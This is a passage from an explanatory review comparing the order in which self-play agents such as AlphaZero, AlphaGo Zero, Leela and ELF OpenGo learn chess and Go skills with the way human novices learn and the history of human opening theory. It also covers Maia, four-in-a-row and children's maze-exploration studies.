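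Leela Chess Zero offers the best chance of an independent check. Volunteers' computers generate its training games, and the project publishes checkpoints from throughout training. One family of Leela networks, T30, uses AlphaZero's architecture, according to *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. But the available accounts of how Leela's openings developed are informal. In *Graphs of evolution of Leela's openings*, a forum thread that Albert Silver started in 2018, one participant remarks that AlphaZero never much favoured the Sicilian defence (1. e4 c5) during training, while Leela had played it for a long time. That remark fits poorly with the 2017 preprint, which lists three versions of the Sicilian among the openings that AlphaZero played frequently.

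According to drmrboss in the Chess.com thread *Opening Choice by Leela*, a later Leela run, T60, instead favoured 1. d4, 1. Nf3 and 1. e4 as first moves, in that order, and answered 1. e4 with 1...e5 and the Berlin defence. AlphaZero also preferred 1. d4 late in training, and two of its four runs preferred the Berlin. But Leela's developers also changed the network and training settings over time, so differences between its runs can't be attributed to the seed alone. Researchers could use the T30 checkpoints to calculate the entropy of the first move throughout training and see whether it ever rises after the network has learned the basic openings.

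## Go: corner sequences, ladders and human opening theory

Go also has a long human record to compare with a self-play program. Researchers traced individual opening sequences through training and tested how well programs handle ladders.

### Corners, joseki and ladders

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures it. The player who occupies or surrounds more of the board wins.

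Surrounding points takes fewer stones in a corner, where the edges of the board already close off two sides, so games usually begin in the corners. Players name a corner point by its distance from the two edges, so the 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both. A joseki is an established sequence of corner moves that players regard as fair to both sides. Often one player gets territory, meaning surrounded points, and the other gets influence, meaning strong stones that face the centre and help in later fights.

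In the 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone on the 3-3 point, underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point. The invader usually gets the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

A ladder is a long forced chase. The attacker leaves a stone with one liberty, the defender extends it by one point to get two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the chain usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a trail of weak stones. A single stone at the far end of the board can therefore decide whether the ladder works.

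### AlphaGo Zero's first three days

AlphaGo Zero was the direct predecessor of AlphaZero and learned in nearly the same way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero for about three days, starting from random parameters. It played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. A new checkpoint replaced the best earlier one for generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

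| Hours of training | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| 3 | Play focuses greedily on capturing stones, as a human beginner's does |
| 10 | The most frequent corner sequence is a weak one |
| 19 | Play shows the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive |
| 36 | AlphaGo Zero becomes stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol |
| 47 | The most frequent corner sequence is a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play |
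| Later | A new variation of the invasion replaces it |
| 70 | Play is balanced, with several fights at once |

The descriptions of play at 3, 19 and 70 hours are each based on a single fast game. The shift from capturing stones to influence resembles AlphaZero's shift from material to king safety in chess. In both games, the skill learned first brings a benefit sooner than the one learned later.

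The table lists no hour for ladders because Silver and colleagues say only that AlphaGo Zero understood them "much later in training". They call this surprising, since ladders are among the first things people learn about Go.

### What the joseki timeline measures

Silver and colleagues give two timelines for corner play. The first shows when each of five human joseki first occurred in the self-play games: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press, and a pincer joseki involving the 3-3 point. The second shows five sequences that were each the most frequent corner sequence at some stage.

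A first occurrence is a very low threshold for onset. AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, so a sequence that turned up once in 68,000 games would typically appear on the timeline within an hour. The order of first occurrences could also partly reflect the sequences' lengths, because a player is more likely to play six particular moves by chance than twelve, and the five joseki vary in length by about that much.

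The frequency plots show how rare these sequences were. None of the five human joseki ever exceeded a frequency of 0.4 per cent, and one stayed below 0.0025 per cent. A sequence counted as a favourite if it was the most frequent in just one of the run's almost 200 iterations, each of 25,000 games. At least two of the five favourites never exceeded 0.06 per cent, so every sequence was rare in the iterations they led.

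Later accounts claim more than the published timelines show. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver recalls that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people played, then discarded some in favour of its own. The timelines show five human joseki and cover about 70 hours of a different run, which used a network half as deep. Plaat reads the timeline as a progression from beginner to advanced play. The weak corner sequence at 10 hours fits that reading, but the times at which the five human joseki appeared are little evidence for or against it, since professionals play all five.

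DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The claim is about how much the system learned, and it could be true even if the system learned everything in a different order from people.

### A second history from Leela Zero

The joseki timeline comes from one training run, so it can't show which parts of the sequence would recur in other runs. Leela Zero, an open-source attempt to reproduce AlphaGo Zero using volunteers' computers, provides a rough check.

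361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) is an informal study on a personal website. It took up to 1,000 self-play games from each of about 110 successive versions of Leela Zero and counted the arrangements of 2 to 12 stones in the corners. It treated rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies as the same pattern.

The pattern left by a 3-3 invasion was extremely rare in the first third of the versions, then quickly became popular, and at one point made up about 5 per cent of all the patterns counted. Other patterns rose and fell in popularity, and one early pattern disappeared completely. The knight's move approach, a common human way to challenge a corner stone, was popular fairly early, declined, and then rose sharply. The one-space enclosure, which uses two stones to guard a corner, had two periods of popularity before the two-space enclosure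 began to replace it.

Leela Zero's usual reply to the 3-3 invasion also changed. According to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, a simple blocking move called the hane appeared about a third of the way through the versions and peaked at around two-thirds. A knight's move then began to replace it, becoming popular only after about three-quarters. AlphaGo Zero also replaced one continuation of the 3-3 invasion with another, and the labels on its frequency plots suggest that the new one involved a knight's move.

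Both programs took up the 3-3 invasion well into training and later changed how they continued it. This is the best sign that corner play develops partly the same way in different runs, but it is based on two runs with different set-ups. Their timing also can't be compared, because the Leela Zero plots show progress by version instead of by hour and the project was still training when the study ended.

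The Leela Zero study also shows how exploration can keep a bad move in the training games. An invasion at the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board, still appeared about once in 250,000 patterns in fairly recent versions. 361points attributes this mostly to the random choice of moves early in each training game. A sequence that persists at a very low frequency may therefore be no evidence of which moves the network rates highly.

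### Ladders in ELF OpenGo

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook built their own version of AlphaZero for Go and, in *ELF OpenGo*, measured its ladder skill throughout a training run. It played about 20 million games on 2,000 graphics processors and trained for 1.5 million steps over 16 days. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than an earlier prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

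The prototype already had trouble with ladders. In its games against professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep their advantage.

To measure the problem, the researchers collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where the prototype had played. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, for a total of 800 positions. At successive checkpoints, they counted how often the network, with its usual search, played a move they classed as a mistake.

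The mistake rate fell over the course of training but fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate stayed the same, rose after each cut, and then fell again. The positions were the same at every checkpoint, so the selection of ladders can't explain these swings. The network still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced them but did not eliminate them.

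A single onset time describes this curve poorly, because a checkpoint from shortly before a cut in the learning rate could pass a threshold for ladder skill that a checkpoint from shortly after would fail. Some of the swings may also reflect overall strength, which varied considerably between checkpoints even against much weaker opponents.

The test positions came from games between programs, and each one mattered to the result, so they may be harder than the simple ladders that people learn first. The mistake rate therefore doesn't show how well ELF OpenGo would play those simple ladders.

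### Do endgame moves come before openings?

Tian and colleagues also asked whether the network learned the end of the game before the beginning. There is good reason to expect this, because search with a random network can distinguish good moves from bad ones only near the end, where it can reach the final score. Once the network can evaluate those late positions, search can use its evaluations to find good moves a little earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening.

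The researchers compared the network's preferred moves with those of the prototype and of professionals in three stages of the game. Agreement on moves 1 to 60 rose later than agreement on the rest. But agreement on moves 61 to 120 rose almost exactly as fast as agreement on moves 121 to 180, which would not be expected if learning had spread gradually backwards from the end of the game. The researchers attribute the delay in the opening to overfitting early in the run, when training relied on too narrow a set of games.

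Agreement with the reference is also an imperfect measure of opening skill, because several early moves may be equally good and a network can play well without choosing the reference's move. The opening curve therefore levelled off at a different height from the others, so any fixed threshold would affect the three stages differently.

### Why a ladder is easy for people and hard for a network

In a ladder, the attacker takes away a liberty, the defender extends, and the pattern repeats one step further along. A person can read it just by tracing the diagonal to see whether it meets a stone. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says that human novices quickly learn to extrapolate the pattern, whereas AlphaGo Zero could not and had to experiment.

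A more specific explanation is the networks' design. AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a point only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone moves one point per layer. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 such layers, and no two points are more than 18 lines apart, so information can cross the board, but the network still has to learn to pass on the right information.

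A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so what it learns in one corner also works in the others. But different layers have different weights, so while a person can repeat the same step, the network has to learn something like that step separately in successive layers. Tian and colleagues suspect that it memorises particular situations instead.

Search doesn't easily fill the gap. A ladder takes four plies to move one point diagonally, so a chase across twelve lines lasts 48 plies. Each simulation adds about one new position to the tree, so reading to the end takes around 48 simulations that all follow the same line. The 1,600 available are enough only if the policy prior favours the ladder moves and the value function doesn't make the line look bad halfway through. Early in training, the prior is nearly uniform over about 300 legal moves, so the search is even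 shallower than AlphaZero's early search in chess.

Self-play may also provide too few examples of ladders. A player who sees that a ladder will fail usually avoids it, so two competent players seldom play one out. As in Nim, an approximate rule is of little use, because positions with working and broken ladders can be almost identical.

KataGo, a strong open-source program, uses a conventional search routine to read ladders and gives the results to its network as input, including which stones the opponent can capture this way. The network then has to learn only how to use this information. This makes sense if the goal is a strong player, but a KataGo run can't show when self-play alone would have taught the network to read ladders. AlphaGo Zero's input, by contrast, contained only the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was.

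### High strength with simple skills missing

Another weakness of KataGo involves stones spread over a wide area. Researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 90 per cent of its games. The program led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games, yet it did not detect that a large group was in danger, which is a basic skill in Go.

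The win rate shows that playing strength is not enough to determine which simpler skills an agent has. It is weak evidence of how often such groups occur in normal play, because the opponent had learned to produce them.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested whether the network's design contributes to both problems. They compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks, which can directly relate any two points on the board, however far apart. Both networks learned from the same one million games between strong human amateurs.

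| Measure | Convolutional only | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Error in recognising ring-shaped groups | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Estimated vulnerability to the ring attack, over 24 games | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Win rate against a set of KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The two networks trained on the same games, so a lack of examples in self-play can't explain the difference between them, and their design must account for much of it. But neither network learned by self-play on this board, and the ladder result covers only finished networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that transformer blocks would make ladders appear earlier in a run like AlphaGo Zero's. The better network still failed on a fifth of the ladder test.

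### Professional openings before AlphaGo

Human opening theory was changing long before programs could contribute to it. Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic Social Learning and the Population Dynamics of Human Behavior*, studied opening moves in six decades of professional Go. They found that players relied on both their own experience and other people's choices, and that some responded to the wider population far more than others. They describe the rise and fall of opening moves as consistent with a long-running arms race in which players look for answers to popular moves.

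This resembles self-play in that the value of an opening depends on how opponents respond. But professionals learn joseki from earlier players, as chess players learn openings, while a program that starts from random play has to find each sequence itself.

The 3-3 invasion shows how hard it is to match an event in training to one in human history. Silver and colleagues describe the version that AlphaGo Zero favoured at 47 hours as common among professionals, while DeepMind presents the early 3-3 invasion as a novelty that defied conventional theory. Both can be true, because the novelty was playing the invasion near the start of the game, before the surrounding stones made it attractive. Counts of corner sequences don't include the stage of the game, so they can't show whether AlphaGo Zero began with the traditional use of the invasion or went straight to the early one.

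Some of AlphaGo Zero's other corner play had no human precedent. In a Go forum post titled *AlphaGo Zero*, Uberdude (2017), a strong amateur, examined 20 published games between the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had first learned from human games. One corner sequence occurred in 8 of the 20 games. AlphaGo Zero took the same side of it every time and won 7 of those games. A database of professional games contained no example of the sequence. Such a sequence has no date in human play, so it can't be included when comparing the order in which humans and AlphaGo Zero discovered sequences.

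### Professional play after AlphaGo

Programs changed professional play soon after AlphaGo's victories. Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (*PNAS*, 2023). They simulated 58 billion game patterns with a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

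Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. Copying could also produce much of this pattern, because a move copied from a program counts as novel the first time a professional plays it, and a program used to evaluate the move will probably rate it highly.

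David Silver says in *AI Finds A Way* that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki and that these have become the norm in top competitions. When people and programs play the same opening today, the people may have learned it from a program, so any test of whether a program retraces human opening theory should use only human games from before 2016.

Tian and colleagues measured how often ELF OpenGo's preferred move matched the one a professional had played, using 1,000 games from 2011 to 2015. The match rate reached about 46 per cent after 125,000 training steps, a twelfth of the full run, and then stayed there while the network continued to grow stronger.

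Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's moves matched those of human professionals 49.0 per cent of the time after three days of training with the smaller network, and 51.3 per cent after 40 days with the larger one. A network trained to imitate human games matched 54.3 per cent of moves in the same professional games, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Strong play therefore overlaps considerably with human-like play but is not identical to it.

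These match rates pool all kinds of moves and use only fairly recent games, so they don't test the historical order directly. A direct test could be to rank the five human joseki by when they first became common among professionals, then compare that ranking with the order in which they became common in training. Five sequences have 120 possible orders, so an exact match would be unlikely by chance, unless their lengths already favour one order.

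A broader test would sort professional openings from before 2016 by decade and find which decade each checkpoint predicts best. If training retraces human theory, early checkpoints should do best on older games and later checkpoints on more recent ones. But professionals may also have become stronger over the decades, so later checkpoints could match later games simply because both the players and the checkpoints make fewer mistakes. Restricting the test to positions where a strong program rates the old and new moves about equally would remove most of that effect. Tian and colleagues released their networks and a record of the whole training run, so other researchers could run this test without training a new agent.

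## Do agents learn in the order that children and novices do?

An agent could retrace the steps of one person learning the game (individual recapitulation) or the history of human theory (historical recapitulation). The two are easy to confuse. Plaat writes that AlphaGo Zero's progress through joseki reminds Go players of when they discovered the same sequences themselves. This compares the program with individuals, and it could hold even if the program found joseki in a completely different order from the one in which professionals introduced them.

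An agent could learn in the same order as beginners without following the order in which ideas emerged historically, or vice versa. A beginner today can learn a twentieth-century chess opening in the first week and may never see one that was popular in 1850.

### Why the orders might match, and why they might not

People and agents both need to learn some concepts before others. A player can't plan a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) to win material without some idea of what the pieces are worth. Easy skills that help immediately should also come early for both, since beginners mostly play other beginners and an untrained network plays itself.

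People have teachers and books, and they know a lot about objects, space and goals before their first game. They also have limited memories and play few games. Self-play agents have no instruction or prior knowledge, but they play millions of games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) mention that 12 million games are enough to take Leela Chess Zero from random moves to superhuman strength. That is more than 160 times the roughly 73,000 games a person would play at ten a day for 20 years.

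These differences could change the order of learning as well as its speed. A person can learn a skill that rarely comes up in play from one sentence of explanation, while an agent has to wait for examples. Ladders in Go may be such a skill, since beginners learn them early and AlphaGo Zero learned them late. Skills that take a great many examples to learn should be relatively easier for the agent.

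### What chess novices learn first

The Steps Method is the official chess course of the Royal Dutch Chess Federation. According to the free chess website Lichess, it follows a child's development from material to space to time. AlphaZero's value function also began with material. But the course is a teaching plan and doesn't measure the order in which children learn. Children who take it may learn about material first simply because their lessons start there.

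*Chess and Education* (Horgan and Morgan, 1986) studied about 50 players aged 6 to 18, most of them from one school club near Memphis. Their ratings ranged from 1100 to over 2500, when the average for American tournament players was 1500. Children played much faster than adults with the same rating and tended to stop looking once they found a satisfactory move. Preadolescent children typically looked no more than one move ahead, even if they were rated above 1500. Adults rated 1300 to 1500 put most of their effort into comparing alternatives. Two people can therefore be equally strong with different skills, so there may be no single order in which humans learn for an agent to match.

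The children were usually strongest in the opening, where they could rely on memorised moves. AlphaZero adopted standard openings only after it had learned roughly what each piece was worth. Coaching may have led the children to learn openings earlier relative to other skills, but the study can't confirm this because even its weakest players could beat most casual adults.

Children without expert coaching would be a better comparison for a self-play agent. Horgan and Morgan visited schools where enthusiastic teachers who knew little about chess encouraged daily play. They found players with very little skill and no sense of strategy, but they don't report what those players learned first.

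It also matters whether a study compares ages or levels of experience. *Chess Expertise and Memory for Chess Positions in Children and Adults* (Schneider, Gruber and colleagues, 1993) replicated and extended a 1978 study by Chi, in which child experts remembered chess positions better than adult novices, although the adults had better general memory spans. An agent's training should therefore be compared with a person's experience of the game rather than with growing up.

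Most of these data are cross-sectional. They compare different people instead of following the same people over time, so they may not show the order in which anyone learns. Suppose players rated 1100 can spot forks but misjudge pawn structure, while players rated 1500 do both well. People could produce this pattern by learning forks first, but it could also arise if the players who understood pawn structure from the start quickly reached 1500 and the rest stayed at 1100.

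Studies of true beginners don't necessarily show the order in which they learn concepts. The research described in PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* estimated each novice's rating from a ten-board puzzle test and measured general abilities with four computerised tasks. Comparing these measures can show which abilities go with stronger play, but not whether a novice learned forks before king safety.

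### The Maia models

The largest set of human data comes from online chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating range, from 1100 to 1900. For each range, they tested the networks on 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions after leaving out the first ten plies and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

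Every Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players near its own rating, with up to about 53 per cent accuracy. The researchers ran the same test on versions of Leela saved at different stages of self-play, which is close to a direct test of individual recapitulation. The last column of the table gives the share of positions where Leela chose the same move as Maia 1100, the model of the lowest-rated group.

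| Leela version | Human rating it predicted best | Accuracy at that rating | Agreement with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% | 32% |
| 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% | 39% |
| 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% | 48% |
| 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% | 54% |
| 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% | 57% |

The version numbers are ratings on Leela's own scale and can't be compared with human ratings. The second column fits individual recapitulation, because weak versions of Leela predicted weak players' moves best and the strongest version predicted strong players' moves best. But each version's accuracy varied only slightly with the players' ratings. Version 2700, for instance, predicted about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

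The last column, however, suggests that Leela did not pass through a stage of playing like a person rated 1100. If it had, an early version should agree most with Maia 1100, but agreement kept rising and the strongest version agreed most. One reason is that weak players still make many sensible moves. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65 per cent of positions. A better test would use only the other 35 per cent, where the choice of move depends on the player's level.

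The Maia data are also cross-sectional, and they include little from the earliest stage of learning. Only about 5 per cent of the site's players are rated below 1000, and many players rated 1100 may have played for years.

*Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with one network and predicts human moves more accurately than the original Maia models in almost every combination of player and opponent ratings. Its advantage is larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. Researchers could use it to estimate the rating at which players typically stop making a particular mistake, then look for the checkpoint at which an agent stops making it. This would still measure moves rather than understanding, since Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a human decision, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), which uses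 Maia as its baseline, notes.

### Four-in-a-row

A smaller game makes it easier to study people and agents with the same measures. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) designed a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board to study human expertise. The game was new to the participants and simple enough for the researchers to model their decisions.

*Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* found that AlphaZero agents planned further ahead and evaluated positions better as they learned, which people had also done in earlier modelling work. This similarity does not show that agents and people improve in the same order, because a different ability could have improved first in each.

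The agents also seem to lack some concepts that people use. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero on four-in-a-row and probed its network for features from the human model. They could detect three-in-a-row but not two-in-a-row. A player must have two pieces in a row before getting three, yet the agent apparently didn't need the concept of two-in-a-row to learn the concept of three-in-a-row. (The probe may also have missed it.)

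The best eight agents were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player, but AlphaZero failed 45 per cent of 92 puzzles in which it could force a win within five moves. A second abstract, also titled *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, reports a failure rate of 93 per cent, so the rate evidently depends on details of the agents or the test.

*Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* tested 156 people aged 8 to 25 on the same game. It compares planning across ages but doesn't follow anyone as they learn the game.

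### Children and agents in the same maze

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) had children navigate DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment for training agents. The children used a controller with the same four actions an agent would have. The researchers planned to test 50 children aged 4 to 5 in one experiment and 60 aged 4 to 6 in another, and they reported preliminary results while still collecting data.

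In the first experiment, children explored a maze freely and then searched for a sweet in a maze with the same layout. The least thorough explorers had covered about 22 per cent of the maze and took 95 steps on average to find the sweet. The most thorough had covered up to 71 per cent and took 66 steps.

Kosoy and colleagues also compared the children with depth-first search, an algorithm that follows a path to its end before backing up to the last unexplored branch. At junctions, the children made the same choice as the algorithm 90 per cent of the time when exploring freely and 96 per cent when searching for the sweet.

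In the second experiment, some children could follow a trail of apples to the goal. They seemed to explore less of the maze than the others, but this did not hurt their performance when the researchers later blocked the direct route.

Systematic exploration could affect the order of learning. Agents that explore by chance tend to learn the last skills in a long chain late, but a child who searches methodically might reach them much sooner. However, Kosoy and colleagues expected trained agents to behave differently but reported no results from any. The children also had only a handful of trials, while agents train for millions of steps, and the experiments measured exploration rather than the order in which skills were learned.

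### How to compare two orders

A fair comparison of people and agents would choose a list of skills in advance and use the same test positions and thresholds for both. It would test the same novices repeatedly, record what anyone taught them, and include several training runs. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) is a step toward such a test, because it studies how the structure of a task affects learning in both people and agents.

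The comparison should use ranks, not hours of practice or numbers of games. The skill with the earliest onset gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of skills and *d* is the difference between a skill's two ranks. Identical orders give a ρ of 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. The ranks in this example are invented.

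| Skill | Novices' rank | Agent's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting material | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard openings | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Forks | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| King safety | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pawn structure | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A random order would agree with the novices' order at least this well about 12 per cent of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders of five skills do. With ten skills, a random order would reach 0.7 less than 2 per cent of the time.

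Prerequisites make agreement by chance more likely here, as they do between training runs. If every learner must learn to count material first, only 24 orders are possible. Nine of them give a ρ of at least 0.7, so the chance of a correlation that high rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

Researchers also need to know how similar the order of learning is from one person to another. If two novices' orders typically have a correlation of 0.5, an agent whose order has the same correlation with a novice's is as close to the human order as another person would be. Researchers could likewise use correlations between training runs to see how much of the difference comes from the seed.

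### Concepts beyond the human path

A list of human skills leaves out anything that agents learn and people don't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, preprint 2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts of this kind. Each candidate concept was a direction in the network's activations that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines in its search.

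Schut and colleagues first took two AlphaZero checkpoints that were 75 Elo points apart and kept only positions where the checkpoints' preferred moves differed. This favoured knowledge from late in training. Then, for each concept, they looked for a "student", the latest checkpoint that chose the final network's move in less than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

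The student trained on example positions for the concept and was tested on new ones. It improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played the concept's positions as well as a self-play checkpoint that had trained for 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

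Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
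| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25 to 46 per cent, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. A puzzle counted as correct if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The later puzzles may have been easier. Some of the gain could also have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, because no control group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles.

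The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb. In one line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to get a long-term advantage. In another, it advanced a pawn beside its own king to gain space. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn principles such as bringing the king to safety early and then apply them too readily, while AlphaZero lacks these habits. If so, some of what it learns late in training is exceptions to principles that human players rarely question.

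This is good evidence that AlphaZero learned concepts that most human players don't, and that experts can pick up at least some of them. It is much weaker evidence about order. The concepts come from late in training because the researchers selected positions on which late checkpoints disagreed. AlphaZero could also have learned unfamiliar concepts early, and this method would probably have missed them.

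The student's success suggests that teaching can replace a long period of self-play, as a coach can save a child years of discovery. But the student was the latest checkpoint that still lacked the concept, so it already had most of AlphaZero's other knowledge. Teaching the same concept to earlier checkpoints would show how much an agent has to know before it can learn the concept. The grandmasters were also experts already, and a novice might learn nothing from the same puzzles.
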